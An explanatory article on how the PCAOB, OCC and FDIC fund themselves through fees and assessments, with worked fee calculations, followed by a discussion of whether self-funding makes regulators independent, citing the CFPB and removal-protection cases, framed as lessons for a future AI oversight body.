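# How the PCAOB and US bank regulators are funded, and what AI oversight proposals take from them

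## How the PCAOB's accounting support fee is set and collected

Most US federal agencies are funded by appropriations, which are money that Congress grants them, usually for one year at a time. Self-funded regulators instead get their budgets from charges on private firms. They include the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of public companies, and two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

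The usual argument for self-funding is that annual appropriations give legislators and firms leverage over an agency. The legislature can cut the agency's budget, and firms that dislike the agency can lobby for the cut. An unrelated budget fight can also close the agency for weeks. A standing charge on industry is supposed to remove both risks and spare taxpayers the expense. People who design oversight for advanced AI look at these regulators because an AI inspectorate would similarly have to pay scarce, expensive specialists every year to examine a few very rich firms.

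Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In an audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. The company pays that firm, which is a reason to have someone check the auditors. The PCAOB (2025) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation. It registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines those that break the rules. Kara Stein, a board member, said in remarks the PCAOB published in December 2025 that its inspectors examine between 220 and 230 audit firms a year and commonly review more than 900 audits.

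### From guidance to an approved budget

Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (15 U.S.C. § 7219) governs the PCAOB's funding. Most of the budget comes from a yearly "accounting support fee" on public companies and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves). The fee does not count as public money of the United States, and the PCAOB does not have to go through Congress's appropriations process. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, must approve both the budget and the fee.

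That approval takes most of a year under the SEC's Budget Rule, which FindLaw reproduces. By March 15, the PCAOB sends the SEC an account of its programs and outlook for the following year. The SEC replies by April 30 with economic assumptions and general guidance. The PCAOB submits a draft budget by July 31, SEC staff review it from August to October, and the SEC returns it with proposed revisions, known as a "passback", by October 31. The board then votes on a budget by November 30, and the SEC votes by December 23. Neither side may publish the draft before the board has adopted a budget and submitted it, so they negotiate in private.

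The passback limits the changes the SEC can make at the final stage. The SEC can approve the budget conditionally and send back changes, but they must be consistent with the draft budget and the passback, and no larger than the changes in those documents. The board then votes again. If the two still disagree on December 23, the SEC's latest conditional version becomes final. The SEC therefore prevails on any demand it made in the passback.

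The SEC's control continues after it approves the budget. Without the SEC's permission, the PCAOB may not move more than $1 million into or out of a program area during the year. It may not start or drop a program unless the approved budget fairly implies the change, and it may not spend above the approved total, whatever the source of the money. Most of these restrictions resemble those that congressional appropriations committees place on federal agencies.

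The 2026 budget went through all of these steps, but late. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the PCAOB sent its outlook in March 2025, but the passback letter did not go out until November 26, almost four weeks after the deadline. The board voted on December 19 and the SEC on January 22, 2026. The budget was delayed because a lapse in appropriations shut down the government in October and November 2025, closing much of the SEC. Self-funding protected the PCAOB's own funding from the shutdown, but its budget still had to wait for the SEC, which runs on appropriations.

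Under the SEC's Budget Rule, if the SEC has not approved a budget when the year begins, the PCAOB continues to operate as though the last approved one were still in force. The PCAOB may also collect enough in one year to cover up to the first five months of the next. It would need this reserve even if budgets were always approved on time, because the year's invoices cannot bring in cash by January 1. Both provisions would be useful to anyone copying section 109 for another regulator, but they are in the SEC's rule, not in the statute.

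### From the budget to a company's bill

The accounting support fee is smaller than the PCAOB's budget because the board first subtracts its other funds. The PCAOB's *2025 Budget by Cost Category* lists a budget of $399.7 million. The board subtracted a net $23.5 million for interest, changes in its reserve, and differences between earlier estimates and actual spending, then another $1.3 million in fees from audit firms. That left $374.9 million to raise through the support fee.

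The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million and its fee was $306.0 million, according to journalist Soyoung Ho's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The $56.1 million gap is more than twice the previous year's, and unspent money from 2025 probably explains a good part of it. In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*, acting chair George Botic put 2025 spending at about 6% under budget, which is roughly $24 million. This would also explain why the fee fell by 18.4% when the budget fell by only 9.4%, and it means companies can't count on a drop of that size every year.

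The PCAOB next splits the fee between issuers and broker-dealers. Issuers, the companies and funds that have sold securities to the public and must file reports with the SEC, owed $280.3 million for 2026. Broker-dealers owed the other $25.7 million, about 8% of the total. Section 109 requires only that the allocation be "equitable" and sets no percentages.

Within each group, every payer owes a pro rata share, meaning a part of the total in proportion to some measure of its size. For broker-dealers the measure is tentative net capital, roughly a firm's liquid assets minus its debts, and those averaging $5 million or less pay nothing. For issuers it is market capitalization, the value of all a company's shares at the market price. The PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding*, the chapter of its rules on the fee, contains a formula that amounts to this:

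$$\text{share}_i = F \times \frac{w_i M_i}{\sum_j w_j M_j}$$

Here $F$ is the issuers' part of the fee ($280.3 million), and $M_i$ is issuer $i$'s average monthly market capitalization over the preceding calendar year. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for an ordinary company and 0.1 for an investment fund. According to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* page, only companies with an average market capitalization above $75 million and funds above $500 million owe a share. The sum in the denominator runs over those issuers.

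The low weight for funds dates from the board's early years, when the ICI, the fund industry's trade association, asked for a separate class for funds and cited legislative history in support of a lower rate. The SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* notice of 2003 already scaled funds' value down by 90%, with a size threshold of $250 million, half of today's. There is a decent argument for the discount, since a stock fund's value consists largely of shares in companies that already pay the fee. Section 109 permits the board to treat classes of issuers differently but doesn't specify a weight for funds. The board chose one-tenth, with SEC approval.

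If the weighted total for all paying issuers were $60 trillion, a company worth $50 billion on average in 2025 would have a share of one part in 1,200. That share of $280.3 million is $233,583, which the PCAOB would round to the nearest $100 and invoice as $233,600, or about $4.67 for each million dollars of market value. A fund of the same size would owe $23,400, and a company just over the $75 million line would owe $400.

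The $60 trillion figure is an assumption, and a larger total would lower the company's bill. Stein put the whole US public equity market at more than $67 trillion in December 2025. With $67 trillion as the denominator, the same company would owe about $209,200.

Because the SEC and the board settle the total before dividing it among companies, a stock market boom brings the PCAOB no extra income. If every company doubled in value, every invoice would stay the same. Section 109 also forbids the PCAOB to collect more than its recoverable expenses, and under the PCAOB's own rules any surplus reduces the next year's fee. Under the formula, the largest companies pay most of the fee. Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes Oxley hit* reported that the first round of invoices went to more than 8,500 companies. Just under two-thirds of them owed $1,000 or less, and the top 1,000 issuers owed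 87% of the total.

### What happens to a company that does not pay

Payment is due 30 days after the PCAOB sends the invoice, and interest accrues at 6% a year from day 31. A company that thinks the PCAOB misclassified it or miscalculated its fee has 60 days to file a petition, and collection stops while the petition is pending. Nonpayment violates federal securities law, and if a company neither pays nor petitions, the PCAOB may send a second invoice by certified mail after day 60 and may report the company to the SEC after day 90.

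None of this would worry a $50 billion company much, since interest on $233,600 is about $14,000 a year. The fee is enforced mainly through a rule for auditors. No registered audit firm may sign an unqualified ("clean") audit opinion for a company until it has confirmed that the company has no past-due share of the fee. Public companies need audited statements for their annual reports and for selling new securities, so a company that refused to pay would soon be in trouble with its investors as well as with the SEC.

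The rule has an exception for companies that need the opinion for an SEC filing or to issue securities. The auditor may sign anyway and notify the PCAOB by the next business day, but the exception lasts at most 15 business days and can be used only once per assessment. The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that auditors may rely on the company's own word that it has paid, and that unpaid interest blocks the opinion just as the unpaid fee does. Enforcement costs almost nothing because the auditors do it. But it depends on the PCAOB's authority over a service that payers cannot do without, and a new regulator in another industry would need an equivalent.

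### Sequestration

Congress kept the PCAOB out of the appropriations process, but the PCAOB is still subject to automatic federal spending cuts, called sequestration. The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026) describes these as yearly across-the-board reductions to certain mandatory spending (spending that continues under standing law without an annual vote). The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calculates the percentages. The rate is 5.7% for most nondefense programs without an exemption, and OMB (2026) expects it to stay there through 2031 and drop to 2.8% in 2032.

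OMB has determined that the PCAOB's budget falls under these cuts. This is strange because, by statute, the PCAOB's fees are not public money. The SEC's order reports OMB's determination without giving reasons.

In practice, the PCAOB may not spend the withheld money in the year of the cut, but gets it back the following year. It withheld $22.8 million in 2025. In 2026 it withheld $20.6 million (5.7% of $362.1 million), and the $22.8 million from 2025 became available. The $2.2 million difference went toward reducing the fee.

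Sequestration therefore costs a body with a steady budget almost nothing. A body with a growing budget loses a little: in 2025 the PCAOB had $21.9 million returned from an earlier year and $22.8 million withheld, so it had to find $0.9 million of savings. A new regulator under the same treatment would be worst off, because it would lose 5.7% of its first budget and have no money from an earlier year to replace it. Legislation could avoid this with an explicit exemption. The PCAOB's experience shows that declaring that the fees are not public money is not enough.

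### Audit firms and fines

The PCAOB inspects audit firms, but they pay almost none of its costs. Their registration and annual fees cover only the expense of processing their applications and reports. In the 2025 budget these fees came to $1.3 million, about a third of one percent of the $374.9 million accounting support fee. The companies that buy the audits pay the rest, so the cost falls indirectly on their shareholders, whom the inspections are meant to protect. An audit firm that is unhappy with an inspection therefore has no funding to withhold. But the companies would like the fee to be low, and a company with something to hide would also like its auditor to be lenient.

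The PCAOB cannot add to its budget by fining firms, which protects it from the charge that it punishes for profit. Section 109 requires the penalties it collects to go to merit scholarships for accounting students. Congress kept some control over this one source of money, since the statute allows the scholarships only to the extent that an appropriations act has made the funds available in advance. In December 2019, Congress gave the board standing authority to spend each year's penalties this way, starting with fiscal year 2021.

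### The SEC's cuts for 2026 and the budget for 2027

The SEC's approval power is strong, and Chairman Paul Atkins used it in the 2026 round. In July 2025, months before the passback, he said he expected the SEC's budget review to cover PCAOB board members' pay. The board then voted unanimously for a budget 9.4% below the previous one. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) gives the old salaries as $672,676 for the chair and $546,891 for each of the other four members. These were to fall to about $323,000 and $317,000, cuts of 52% and 42%.

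Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, justified the SEC's close attention by arguing that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". Companies cannot refuse to pay it and no elected body votes on it, so in his view the SEC has to hold it down. As an SEC commissioner in 2007, he had voted against the PCAOB's budget over a 3.3% rise in board salaries, arguing that if the SEC did not oversee them, nobody else could. He is right about the structure, because section 109 gives oversight of the yearly budget to the SEC alone and leaves Congress out.

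Board members disagreed about whether the cuts were wise. Stein voted for the budget but worried about keeping talented staff, and pointed out that the statute calls for pay comparable to the private sector's. Christina Ho, another member, thought the cut was too small after a rise of about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and noted that the board had underspent its budget by an average of more than 7% a year since 2018. Francine McKenna, an accounting lecturer, told CFO Dive that enforcement was "what's really going to be squeezed".

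The PCAOB's budget cut appears moderate. It is 3.7% when measured against actual 2025 spending, and planned headcount falls from 864 to 817. This constrains the PCAOB but hardly cripples it, and is milder than the attempt in Congress, which had just failed, to fold it into the SEC. The pay cuts save only about $1.3 million of the $37.6 million total. They matter more as a sign of the SEC's authority over the board, which adopted them before the SEC had to impose them through a conditional approval.

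Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reported on November 23 that the board had cut its budget again, to $350 million, about 3% below the 2026 figure. The SEC has until December 23 to approve the budget and had not announced its approval as of early December 2026. If the SEC is late again, the PCAOB will start 2027 under the larger 2026 budget of $362.1 million.

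## How the OCC and the FDIC charge banks

Unlike the PCAOB, the OCC and the FDIC set their own rates without another agency's approval. Both agencies use the term "assessment" for a compulsory charge on the firms under their authority, calculated by a published formula. The two assessments pay for different things, though people often group them together because they share a name.

National banks pay assessments to both the OCC and the FDIC. The OCC's assessment is a supervision fee that covers the cost of examining national banks and federal savings associations, which have federal rather than state charters. The FDIC's assessment is a premium for insuring deposits, normally up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The premiums go into the Deposit Insurance Fund, which bears the loss when a bank fails and also pays the FDIC's running costs, including its own bank examiners.

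### The OCC's schedule

Several sections of federal banking law (12 U.S.C. §§ 16, 481, 482 and 1467) let the Comptroller of the Currency, who runs the OCC, charge banks for the agency's expenses. Section 16 gives the Comptroller wide discretion in setting these charges, which can reflect a bank's activities, the amount and type of its assets, its condition and any other factor the Comptroller thinks appropriate. Under the same section, the money does not count as government funds.

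Part 8 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires each bank to pay twice a year. The payment due March 31 covers January to June and is based on the assets the bank reported for December 31. The payment due September 30 covers July to December and is based on the figures for June 30. The OCC gives at least seven business days' notice and then debits the bank's account, so it does not need a rule like the PCAOB's on auditors.

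The table shows the half-yearly charge in the OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025), the bulletin in force through December 2026. The last column applies the 25% cut that the OCC announced on December 1, 2026 for 2027.

| Total assets | Charge at the bottom of the bracket, 2026 | Each further $1 million, 2026 | Each further $1 million, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
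| Up to $2 million | $2,086 | none | none |
| $2–20 million | $2,086 | $82.45 | $61.84 |
| $20–100 million | $3,570 | $65.96 | $49.47 |
| $100–200 million | $8,846 | $42.87 | $32.15 |
| $200 million–$1 billion | $13,132 | $41.11 | $30.83 |
| $1–2 billion | $46,020 | $39.57 | $29.68 |
| $2–6 billion | $85,591 | $35.17 | $26.38 |
| $6–20 billion | $226,287 | $29.93 | $22.45 |
| $20–40 billion | $645,293 | $28.18 | $21.14 |
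| $40–250 billion | $1,208,933 | $27.73 | $20.79 |
| Over $250 billion | $7,031,393 | $27.45 | $20.59 |

These are marginal rates, like income tax brackets, except that they fall as the bank gets bigger. A bank with assets $x$, in a bracket that starts at $T$ with a charge of $B$ and a marginal rate of $r$, owes

$$A(x) = B + r\,(x - T)$$

A small bank with $500 million in assets owes $25,465 per half-year in 2026, which is $13,132 plus $41.11 for each million above $200 million. That comes to about $50,900 for the year. A bank with $3 trillion, comparable to the largest in the country, owes $82.5 million per half-year, or $165 million for the year. The large bank has 6,000 times the assets but pays about 3,240 times as much, which works out to $55 a year per million dollars of assets, compared with $102 for the small bank. The 2027 cut lowers the yearly bills to about $38,200 and $124 million.

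The falling rate fits the idea that examining a bank ten times as large takes less than ten times the work. But nearly all of the fall happens below $20 billion in assets, and above that the charge is close to proportional to assets. The September 2025 cut helped flatten the rate by taking 30% off the rates for assets up to $40 billion and 22% off the rates above that (OCC, 2025). These cuts imply that the marginal rate just below $40 billion used to be about 13% higher than the rate just above it, and is now less than 2% higher.

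### Adjustments for the work a bank causes

Supervisors rate every bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious danger of failing). The OCC adds a surcharge of 50% for banks rated 3 and 100% for those rated 4 or 5, on the grounds that they need more supervision. The small bank in the example would pay $38,198 per half-year with a 3 and $50,931 with a 4.

The surcharge has far less effect on the large bank, because it applies only to the charge on the first $250 billion of assets. A rating of 4 would add $7.0 million to an $82.5 million bill, or 8.5%. A $3 trillion bank in serious trouble very likely needs more than 8.5% extra supervision compared with a healthy one. The trade news site Regulatory Report wrote in November 2024 that the OCC was raising the cap to $250 billion, so the surcharge on the largest banks used to be smaller.

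When one company owns several national banks, all but the largest get 12% off the general assessment. The OCC calls these "non-lead" banks. Presumably the discount exists because sister banks share systems and managers that examiners have already looked at.

Total assets are a poor measure of how much work it takes to supervise some banks. An independent trust bank manages other people's money, which does not appear on its balance sheet, so the OCC adds a second charge based on the assets the bank manages. In 2026 this charge is $15,961 every six months on up to $1 billion and $92,182 on $100 billion. Credit card banks also pay extra for card debts that are off their balance sheets. Issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed dollar value) will start paying in September 2027, with a 35% discount on the assets that back the tokens.

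The OCC bills by the hour only for special examinations and investigations. The rate was $137 in 2026, down from $176 before September 2025, and falls to $131 in 2027. All other charges in the system use assets and ratings as a rough estimate of cost instead of measuring the work directly.

### Why the OCC ended up with a surplus

Regulatory Report recorded a planned 16% increase in the OCC's rates for 2025 on assets above $40 billion. Jonathan Gould took office as Comptroller in July 2025 and announced the September cuts about six weeks later. In its August release, the OCC (2025) counted this as the fifth decrease since 2017, and Gould credited more efficient supervision. The OCC then held its rates for 2026 and cut them by 25% for 2027. Together, the two cuts leave marginal rates 47.5% lower than in the first half of 2025 for assets up to $40 billion, and 41.5% lower for assets above that.

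The OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* attributes the latest cut to efficiencies and to a surplus that had been growing faster than the agency's budget needs. Such a surplus is a natural result of the formula. The PCAOB divides up a fixed total, but the OCC sets rates and collects whatever they yield. If bank assets grow by 5%, the OCC's income grows by nearly 5% without anyone deciding that supervision should cost more.

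The OCC's income can fall the same way. If the $3 trillion bank swapped its federal charter for a state one, the OCC would lose as much as it collects from 3,240 banks with $500 million each. A regulator that charges fixed rates and has a few very large payers therefore needs a reserve, but it is hard to decide how large that reserve should be before the payers get some of it back. Under its rules, the PCAOB applies any surplus to the next year's fee, while at the OCC the Comptroller decides.

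The Comptroller, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, sets the rates alone and publishes them in a notice. Neither Congress nor the banks vote on them, and the OCC has no equivalent of the SEC's conditional approval. Congress could still change the law, and a president who wants lower fees can appoint a Comptroller who agrees.

### The FDIC's premium

The FDIC charges every bank it insures, whether the charter is federal or state. EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026) put the number at 4,205 institutions in the third quarter of 2026. Each pays quarterly, and the formula is

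$$\text{quarterly premium} = \frac{r}{4} \times (\bar{A} - \bar{E})$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the bank's average consolidated total assets over the quarter, $\bar{E}$ is its average tangible equity and $r$ is a yearly rate that depends on the bank's risk. Equity is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else's. Subtracting it from assets leaves roughly what the bank owes to depositors and other creditors. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the FDIC based the charge on domestic deposits. The Act moved part of the cost to large banks, which borrow more from sources other than depositors.

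The FDIC quotes $r$ in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. In the schedule that took effect in January 2023, small banks pay between 2.5 and 32 basis points and large ones between 2.5 and 42. The FDIC estimates the chance that an established bank with less than $10 billion in assets will fail within about three years, using a statistical model fitted to past failures. The model uses supervisors' ratings and financial measures such as capital, profits, bad loans, rapid growth and the mix of loans. A small bank with one of the two best ratings pays at most 18 basis points.

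Larger banks fail too rarely for that method to work well, so the FDIC uses a scorecard that combines how likely a bank is to fail under stress with how much its failure would cost the fund. The FDIC can then raise or lower the score by a limited amount if it thinks the scorecard leaves out something relevant.

Suppose the $500 million bank has $50 million of tangible equity and a rate of 5 basis points. Its base is $450 million, and it owes the FDIC $56,250 a quarter, or $225,000 a year, more than four times its 2026 bill from the OCC. If its condition worsened enough for it to pay the top small-bank rate of 32 basis points, its premium would rise to $1.44 million a year. The OCC's surcharge would add about $51,000.

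### The Deposit Insurance Fund

Most of the money from assessments stays in the fund for years. In the *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*, the FDIC's chief financial officer, Marshall Gentry, reported $3.0 billion in assessment revenue for the quarter, $1.2 billion in interest on the fund's Treasury securities and $0.6 billion in operating expenses. The expenses equaled a fifth of the assessments, and the interest alone could have covered them twice. Few regulators could fund themselves this way, because the fund took decades of assessments to build.

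Bank failures cost the fund little in a quiet year. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues* that the August failure of Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank would cost the fund an estimated $5.5 million, which is less than 1% of one quarter's operating expenses. The fund is meant for periods like 2008 to 2013, when almost 500 banks failed at a cost to the fund of about $73 billion.

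The FDIC uses the reserve ratio, the insurance fund's balance divided by the deposits it insures, to judge whether the fund is large enough. If the ratio falls below the legal minimum of 1.35%, the FDIC must adopt a plan to restore it, normally within eight years. That happened in 2020, when deposits surged during the pandemic, and the FDIC later raised every bank's rate by 2 basis points to speed up the recovery. The ratio recovered to 1.36% in June 2025, according to Regulatory Report's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025), and the plan ended.

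At the end of June 2026 the fund held $161.1 billion, or 1.48% of insured deposits, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. Those figures imply about $10.9 trillion of insured deposits. The FDIC kept its long-term target at 2% for 2026, which would require roughly $218 billion. The fund was therefore about $57 billion below the target and about $14 billion above the legal minimum. A fast rise in insured deposits can lower the ratio even if no bank fails.

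The FDIC's board sets the premiums by regulation, after public comment, and can move the whole schedule up or down by as much as 2 basis points without seeking comment again. It also sets the reserve target, and EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026) reported a unanimous vote on the 2027 target on November 17. No outside body can veto either decision, but the law constrains the board more than the Comptroller, because premiums must reflect risk and the fund must meet its minimum. The Comptroller holds one of the board's five seats by statute, and so sets one of a national bank's two charges alone and votes on the other.

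### Supervisory cost and expected loss

A bank can lower its FDIC charge, but not its OCC charge, by replacing debt with equity. Suppose the $500 million bank replaces $10 million of borrowing with new equity. Its total assets stay the same, so its OCC bill does too. Its FDIC base falls by $10 million, which saves $5,000 a year at 5 basis points, and its rate may also fall because it is less likely to fail. The OCC's formula gives the bank a reason to avoid a bad rating but otherwise depends little on risk. A safe bank and a somewhat riskier one of equal size, both with a rating of 2, pay the OCC the same amount. This is reasonable for a charge that only has to cover examiners' salaries and other known costs.

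A premium has to cover costs that aren't known yet. In the simplest model, the fair yearly rate is the chance that a bank fails in a year multiplied by the share of its assessment base that the fund would lose. If one bank in 500 fails each year and the average failure costs the fund 20% of the base, the rate should be 0.2% × 20%, or 4 basis points. These inputs are made up, but the resulting rate is close to what healthy banks pay.

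The FDIC can estimate such inputs because it has insured banks since 1934, has seen thousands of them fail, and has detailed quarterly accounts for both failed and surviving banks. With only one or two failures on record, an insurer could not tell whether the yearly chance of failure was one in 100 or one in 2,000. At the same 20% loss, the expected yearly loss would be 20 basis points in the first case and 1 in the second. The insurer might still be able to rank firms from safest to riskiest, but it would have to guess how much more the riskiest should pay. An agency can set a supervision fee without such a record, because it can estimate next year's payroll without knowing how often the firms it examines will fail.

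Premiums also require an insured event, a defined occurrence that obliges the fund to pay. For the FDIC, this event occurs when a bank's supervisor closes it. The closure has a definite date, the FDIC owes depositors a sum it can calculate, and its loss is whatever it cannot recover by selling the bank's assets. Without such an event, a fund has nobody to pay, and no one can tell whether $161 billion is too much or too little.

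Even the FDIC has had to cover losses it did not insure. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, most of their deposits were above the insurance limit. On the recommendation of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, the Treasury secretary approved an exception that protected all depositors, to stop a wider run. The FDIC had not priced this protection into its premiums because the law did not guarantee it.

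The law required the FDIC to recover the cost from banks through a special assessment. In its November 2023 rule, the FDIC estimated that cost at $16.3 billion and based the assessment on a different measure, each bank's uninsured deposits at the end of 2022 minus the first $5 billion. The rate was about 13.4 basis points a year, paid in eight quarterly installments starting in 2024. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits owed about $134 million a year for two years. The charge fell on the banks that had gained most from the rescue, since their uninsured depositors had the most reason to run. Charging banks afterward worked because more than a hundred solvent banking groups remained to share the cost.

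## Whether self-funding makes a regulator independent

The PCAOB, the OCC and the FDIC can all pay their staff without Congress approving their budgets. Supporters say this makes them independent, while critics say a regulator funded by fees depends on the firms that pay them. A regulator could be protected from politicians but still afraid of losing a large payer, or the reverse, so each claim needs its own evidence.

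### What Congress gives up

Budgetary independence is a regulator's freedom to set and spend its budget without approval from the legislature or the executive. The PCAOB doesn't fully have it, because the SEC approves its budget every year. *Self-Funding and Agency Independence* (Kruly, 2013) uses a narrower test that concerns only Congress. An agency is self-funded under this test if its money comes from a source other than Congress and it can spend that money without Congress's permission. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges the industry fees for its regulatory work but fails the test, because it may collect them only in the amounts that appropriations acts require. A law can therefore make firms pay for a regulator without reducing Congress's control over it.

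Congress can exert considerable control over an agency by cutting its budget, threatening to cut it, or attaching a rider, a condition that forbids spending on some activity. Kruly notes that restraining an agency this way is usually easier than passing ordinary legislation, because the budget comes up every year and a veto does little to prevent cuts. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, complained that Congress had "held the SEC captive" by threatening its funding over important rules.

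*Agency Finance in the Age of Executive Government* (DeMuth and Greve, 2016) describes what happens when Congress lacks this power. In November 2014 President Obama changed immigration policy on his own authority. Opponents in Congress announced a rider to block the change but had to retract the plan within days. The agency that processes immigration applications covered nearly all of its budget from application fees, so it had no appropriation to attach a rider to.

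DeMuth and Greve object to self-funding because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and spend, and because they expect agencies that raise their own money to use it to expand. They describe the accounting support fee as "plainly a tax on non-regulated parties", since the PCAOB regulates auditors but bills other companies. They also cite the FCC's universal service charge, which pays for phone and internet subsidies and doesn't go through appropriations. The FCC resets the rate every quarter to match its spending. In the second quarter of 2015 the rate was 17.4%, while the telephone tax set by Congress was 3%.

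This objection is strongest where one body decides both how much to spend and how much to charge. It is weaker against the PCAOB, which needs the SEC to approve its budget and fee. The OCC needs no such approval. Its rates have fallen lately, but under a Comptroller who wanted them lower.

Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, accepts some loss of accountability to protect a scattered public from a well-organized industry. She thinks an agency needs more than protection of its leaders from dismissal, because interest groups can still influence it through its budget. The Consumer Product Safety Commission sends its budget request directly to Congress as well as to the White House, yet its budget went decades without a significant increase above inflation. Barkow considers compulsory fees on industry a stronger protection, though she thinks they backfired at the bank regulators.

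When an agency funds itself, the president gains some of the influence that Congress loses, since the president nominates most agency heads. Kruly grants this but argues that self-funded agencies usually have other protections from the White House. Of the eight he surveyed, seven could go to court without the Justice Department, and most could send testimony to Congress without White House clearance. Only three had heads whom the president could not dismiss at will. He still concluded that self-funded agencies were probably the most structurally independent in the federal government.

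### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

Self-funding doesn't stop Congress from abolishing an agency. In April 2025 the House Financial Services Committee approved a plan to transfer the PCAOB's duties to the SEC within a year of enactment. The plan went into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed 215 to 214 on May 22, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The plan would also have ended the accounting support fee.

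The bill was a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but must stick to budget matters under the Byrd Rule. On June 19 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's procedures, ruled that the PCAOB provision changed policy rather than the budget, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. Keeping the provision would have required 60 votes, so the Senate dropped it.

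So the PCAOB survived because of a Senate procedure. Barkow relays a warning that an agency outside the normal budget process may be more likely to be terminated. This is plausible, since a Congress that can't cut an agency's budget might try to abolish the agency instead. One episode can't establish that, because the sponsors might have tried to abolish the PCAOB even if it had been funded by appropriations.

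But self-funding does keep a regulator running when Congress fails to pass the appropriations that other agencies depend on. That matters a lot when the House majority is a single vote and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Its director can request as much money as he or she judges reasonably necessary from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a cap originally set at 12% of the Fed's operating expenses. The CFPB doesn't rely on congressional appropriations or on fees from the firms it supervises, so in principle it doesn't have to please Congress or those firms to keep its funding.

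In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that this arrangement violates the Constitution's Appropriations Clause. The majority held that an appropriation only has to be a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for spending it. *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution* argues that the Court should have intervened to preserve the separation of powers.

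The Trusted Professional reported that in June 2025 the parliamentarian ruled out both the PCAOB plan and a proposed cap on the CFPB's funding. But in July Congress passed a revised version that lowered the CFPB's cap from 12% to 6.5%.

In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that the CFPB could not draw any money from the Federal Reserve. The law lets the bureau draw on the Fed's "combined earnings". The department read "earnings" as profits, and the Fed had been losing money since September 2022, according to PYMNTS. Russell Vought, who was both the bureau's acting director and the head of the White House's budget office, had asked for the opinion.

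Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this reading on December 30. She held that "earnings" means the Fed's total earnings and that the bureau may not create a lapse in its funding by refusing to ask for money, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal District Court Clarifies CFPB Injunction, Rejects OLC Funding Theory* (2025). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that her reading creates a serious problem under the Appropriations Clause.

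Vought disclosed a request for money in January 2026, but his letter to the Fed suggested he might not make another that year. Consumer groups asked a California court to make him request more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court*. In June a federal appeals court let the trial judge reconsider an order blocking more than 1,400 dismissals at the CFPB. *Divided D.C. Circuit Grants Limited Remand In CFPB Firings Injunction Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) lists changes to the bureau's funding among the reasons for the remand.

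The CFPB's designers gave its director control of the bureau's funding to protect it from a hostile Congress. But a director who opposes the bureau can shrink it by not requesting money. The PCAOB is better protected against this, because its last approved budget stays in force if nobody approves a new one.

### What secure money is worth if the leaders can be dismissed

For-cause removal protection means the president can dismiss an official only for reasons such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and it became the usual mark of an independent agency.

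PCAOB board members lost their protection from removal in 2010. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, only the SEC could remove them, and only for cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could likewise remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, the Court held that the two layers of protection together were unconstitutional and struck out the board members' layer, but it left the funding provisions in place. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss board members at will. It removed the chair, William Duhnke, in June 2021, under President Biden. Another chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, under President Trump, after SEC Chairman Atkins asked her to resign.

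Three self-funded agencies in Kruly's survey had heads whom the president could not remove at will: the Federal Reserve, the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Supreme Court struck down the CFPB director's protection in *Seila Law* (2020) and the housing agency director's in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021).

On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. It held that an agency that carries out a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, and that the president must be able to remove its leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. On the same day, in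 *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new regulator could hardly claim.

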